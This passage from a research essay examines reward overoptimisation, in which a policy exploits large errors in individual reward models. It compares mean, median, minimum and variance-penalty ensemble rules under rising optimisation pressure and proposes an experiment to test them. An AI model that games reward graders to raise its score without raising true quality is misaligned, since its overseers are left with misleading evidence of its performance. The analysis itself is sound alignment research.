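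The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. A model can't learn to repeat a response it would produce only once in a trillion attempts. The measurements are also mostly reassuring. The scores of two reward models looked light-tailed on most tests, including one on 16,000 responses from a language model. A direct search for high-scoring text found little to exploit. If a model gave the best text from that search 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. But both reward models dated from 2024 or earlier, and each was tested alone. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

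One heavy-tailed grader among five gives the mean a heavy upper tail, but not the minimum, the median or the linear pool. Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward, but this removes only the extreme failure. The four evaluators' reward couldn't exceed zero, yet it still led to a collapse in accuracy.

### Does the best rule depend on the pressure?

A simple calculation shows how the ranking of rules could change. Suppose five graders score responses whose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and each grader adds independent normal noise with variance 1. Each grader also overrates a random one in 10,000 responses by 50 points. The table gives the approximate average quality of the response that each rule chooses.

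| Candidates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.60 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.21 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.4 |

With few candidates, gross errors are rare, and the mean selects better responses than the median because it is more precise. With 10,000 candidates, about five have a gross error, and the mean almost always selects one of them. As the number of candidates grows, the quality of the response selected by the mean rises and then falls, much like the curves that Gao and colleagues measured, while the quality of the response selected by the median keeps rising. But if all five graders made their gross errors on the same responses, the median's results would also rise and then fall. So more optimisation should change which method is better only where the largest errors are specific to individual graders.

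Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels fit this account, since the mean fell behind the cautious rules only under strong search. Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results show no consistent shift. The next table shows how far a cautious rule (the mean minus the standard deviation) led the plain mean at the strongest and weakest penalties they tried for each size of grader.

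| Task, size of grader, pretraining | Strongest penalty | Weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, largest, separate | −0.03 | +0.04 |
| Dialogue, largest, shared | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Dialogue, smallest, separate | −0.04 | −0.58 |
| Dialogue, smallest, shared | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Summaries, largest, separate | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Summaries, largest, shared | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| Summaries, smallest, separate | 0.00 | −0.14 |
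| Summaries, smallest, shared | 0.00 | +0.13 |

The choice of rule matters more when the penalty is weak, but the cautious rule gains in four cases and loses in the other four. Differences this inconsistent may be mostly noise between training runs. The comparison is also confounded, because subtracting the standard deviation changes the spread of the scores, so the same penalty lets the model move a different amount. These results don't include the minimum.

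The best rule for combining reward models plausibly depends on how strongly the model is optimised against the combined score, but the direct evidence comes mainly from one synthetic setting with noisy labels.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would cross three factors: the combining rule, the amount of optimisation and the source of diversity in the ensemble. The members of one ensemble would differ only in fine-tuning seed, those of another would be pretrained separately, and those of a third would come from different model families and use different training data. Each ensemble's scores would be put on a scale with a common zero and unit, then combined using the mean, median, minimum, soft minimum, variance penalty and a capped mean. The rules should be compared at equal KL divergence as well as at equal penalty strength, because the spread of the combined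 scores depends on the rule.

Most of this could be done without training a policy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to calculate the true reward of the ideal policy from the starting policy's responses alone. The experimenters would sample perhaps 10,000 responses per prompt, score each with every grader and obtain a trusted measure of its quality. They could then estimate the ideal policy's true reward for any rule at any penalty by averaging the trusted measure, with each response weighted by exp(combined score/beta). The same scores also give the best-of-n curves. The estimate becomes unreliable when the penalty is weak, because a few responses then receive most of the weight.

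The experimenters would still need to train policies to apply the strongest optimisation pressure. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to the ideal policy, but PPO and two other training methods fell well short of it. A rule that is best for the ideal policy might therefore not be best in practice. The experimenters would train several policies per condition, continuing well past the peak, and save versions along the way.

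The measure of quality matters most, and a larger reward model trained on the same preferences would not be good enough. Mathematics and code allow exact checks, but for open-ended responses the experimenters would need new human judgments of each trained policy's responses. They would also need many prompts, because telling a 90% win rate from 89% takes about 15,000 prompts per rule if each rule gets different prompts, though fewer if all the rules share them.

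If overoptimisation comes from large errors in individual reward models, the cautious rules should overtake the mean as optimisation pressure rises, and their lead should be largest in the diverse ensembles. If it comes from errors the models share, performance under every rule should start to fall at about the same point, and only different graders or new labels would move that point.
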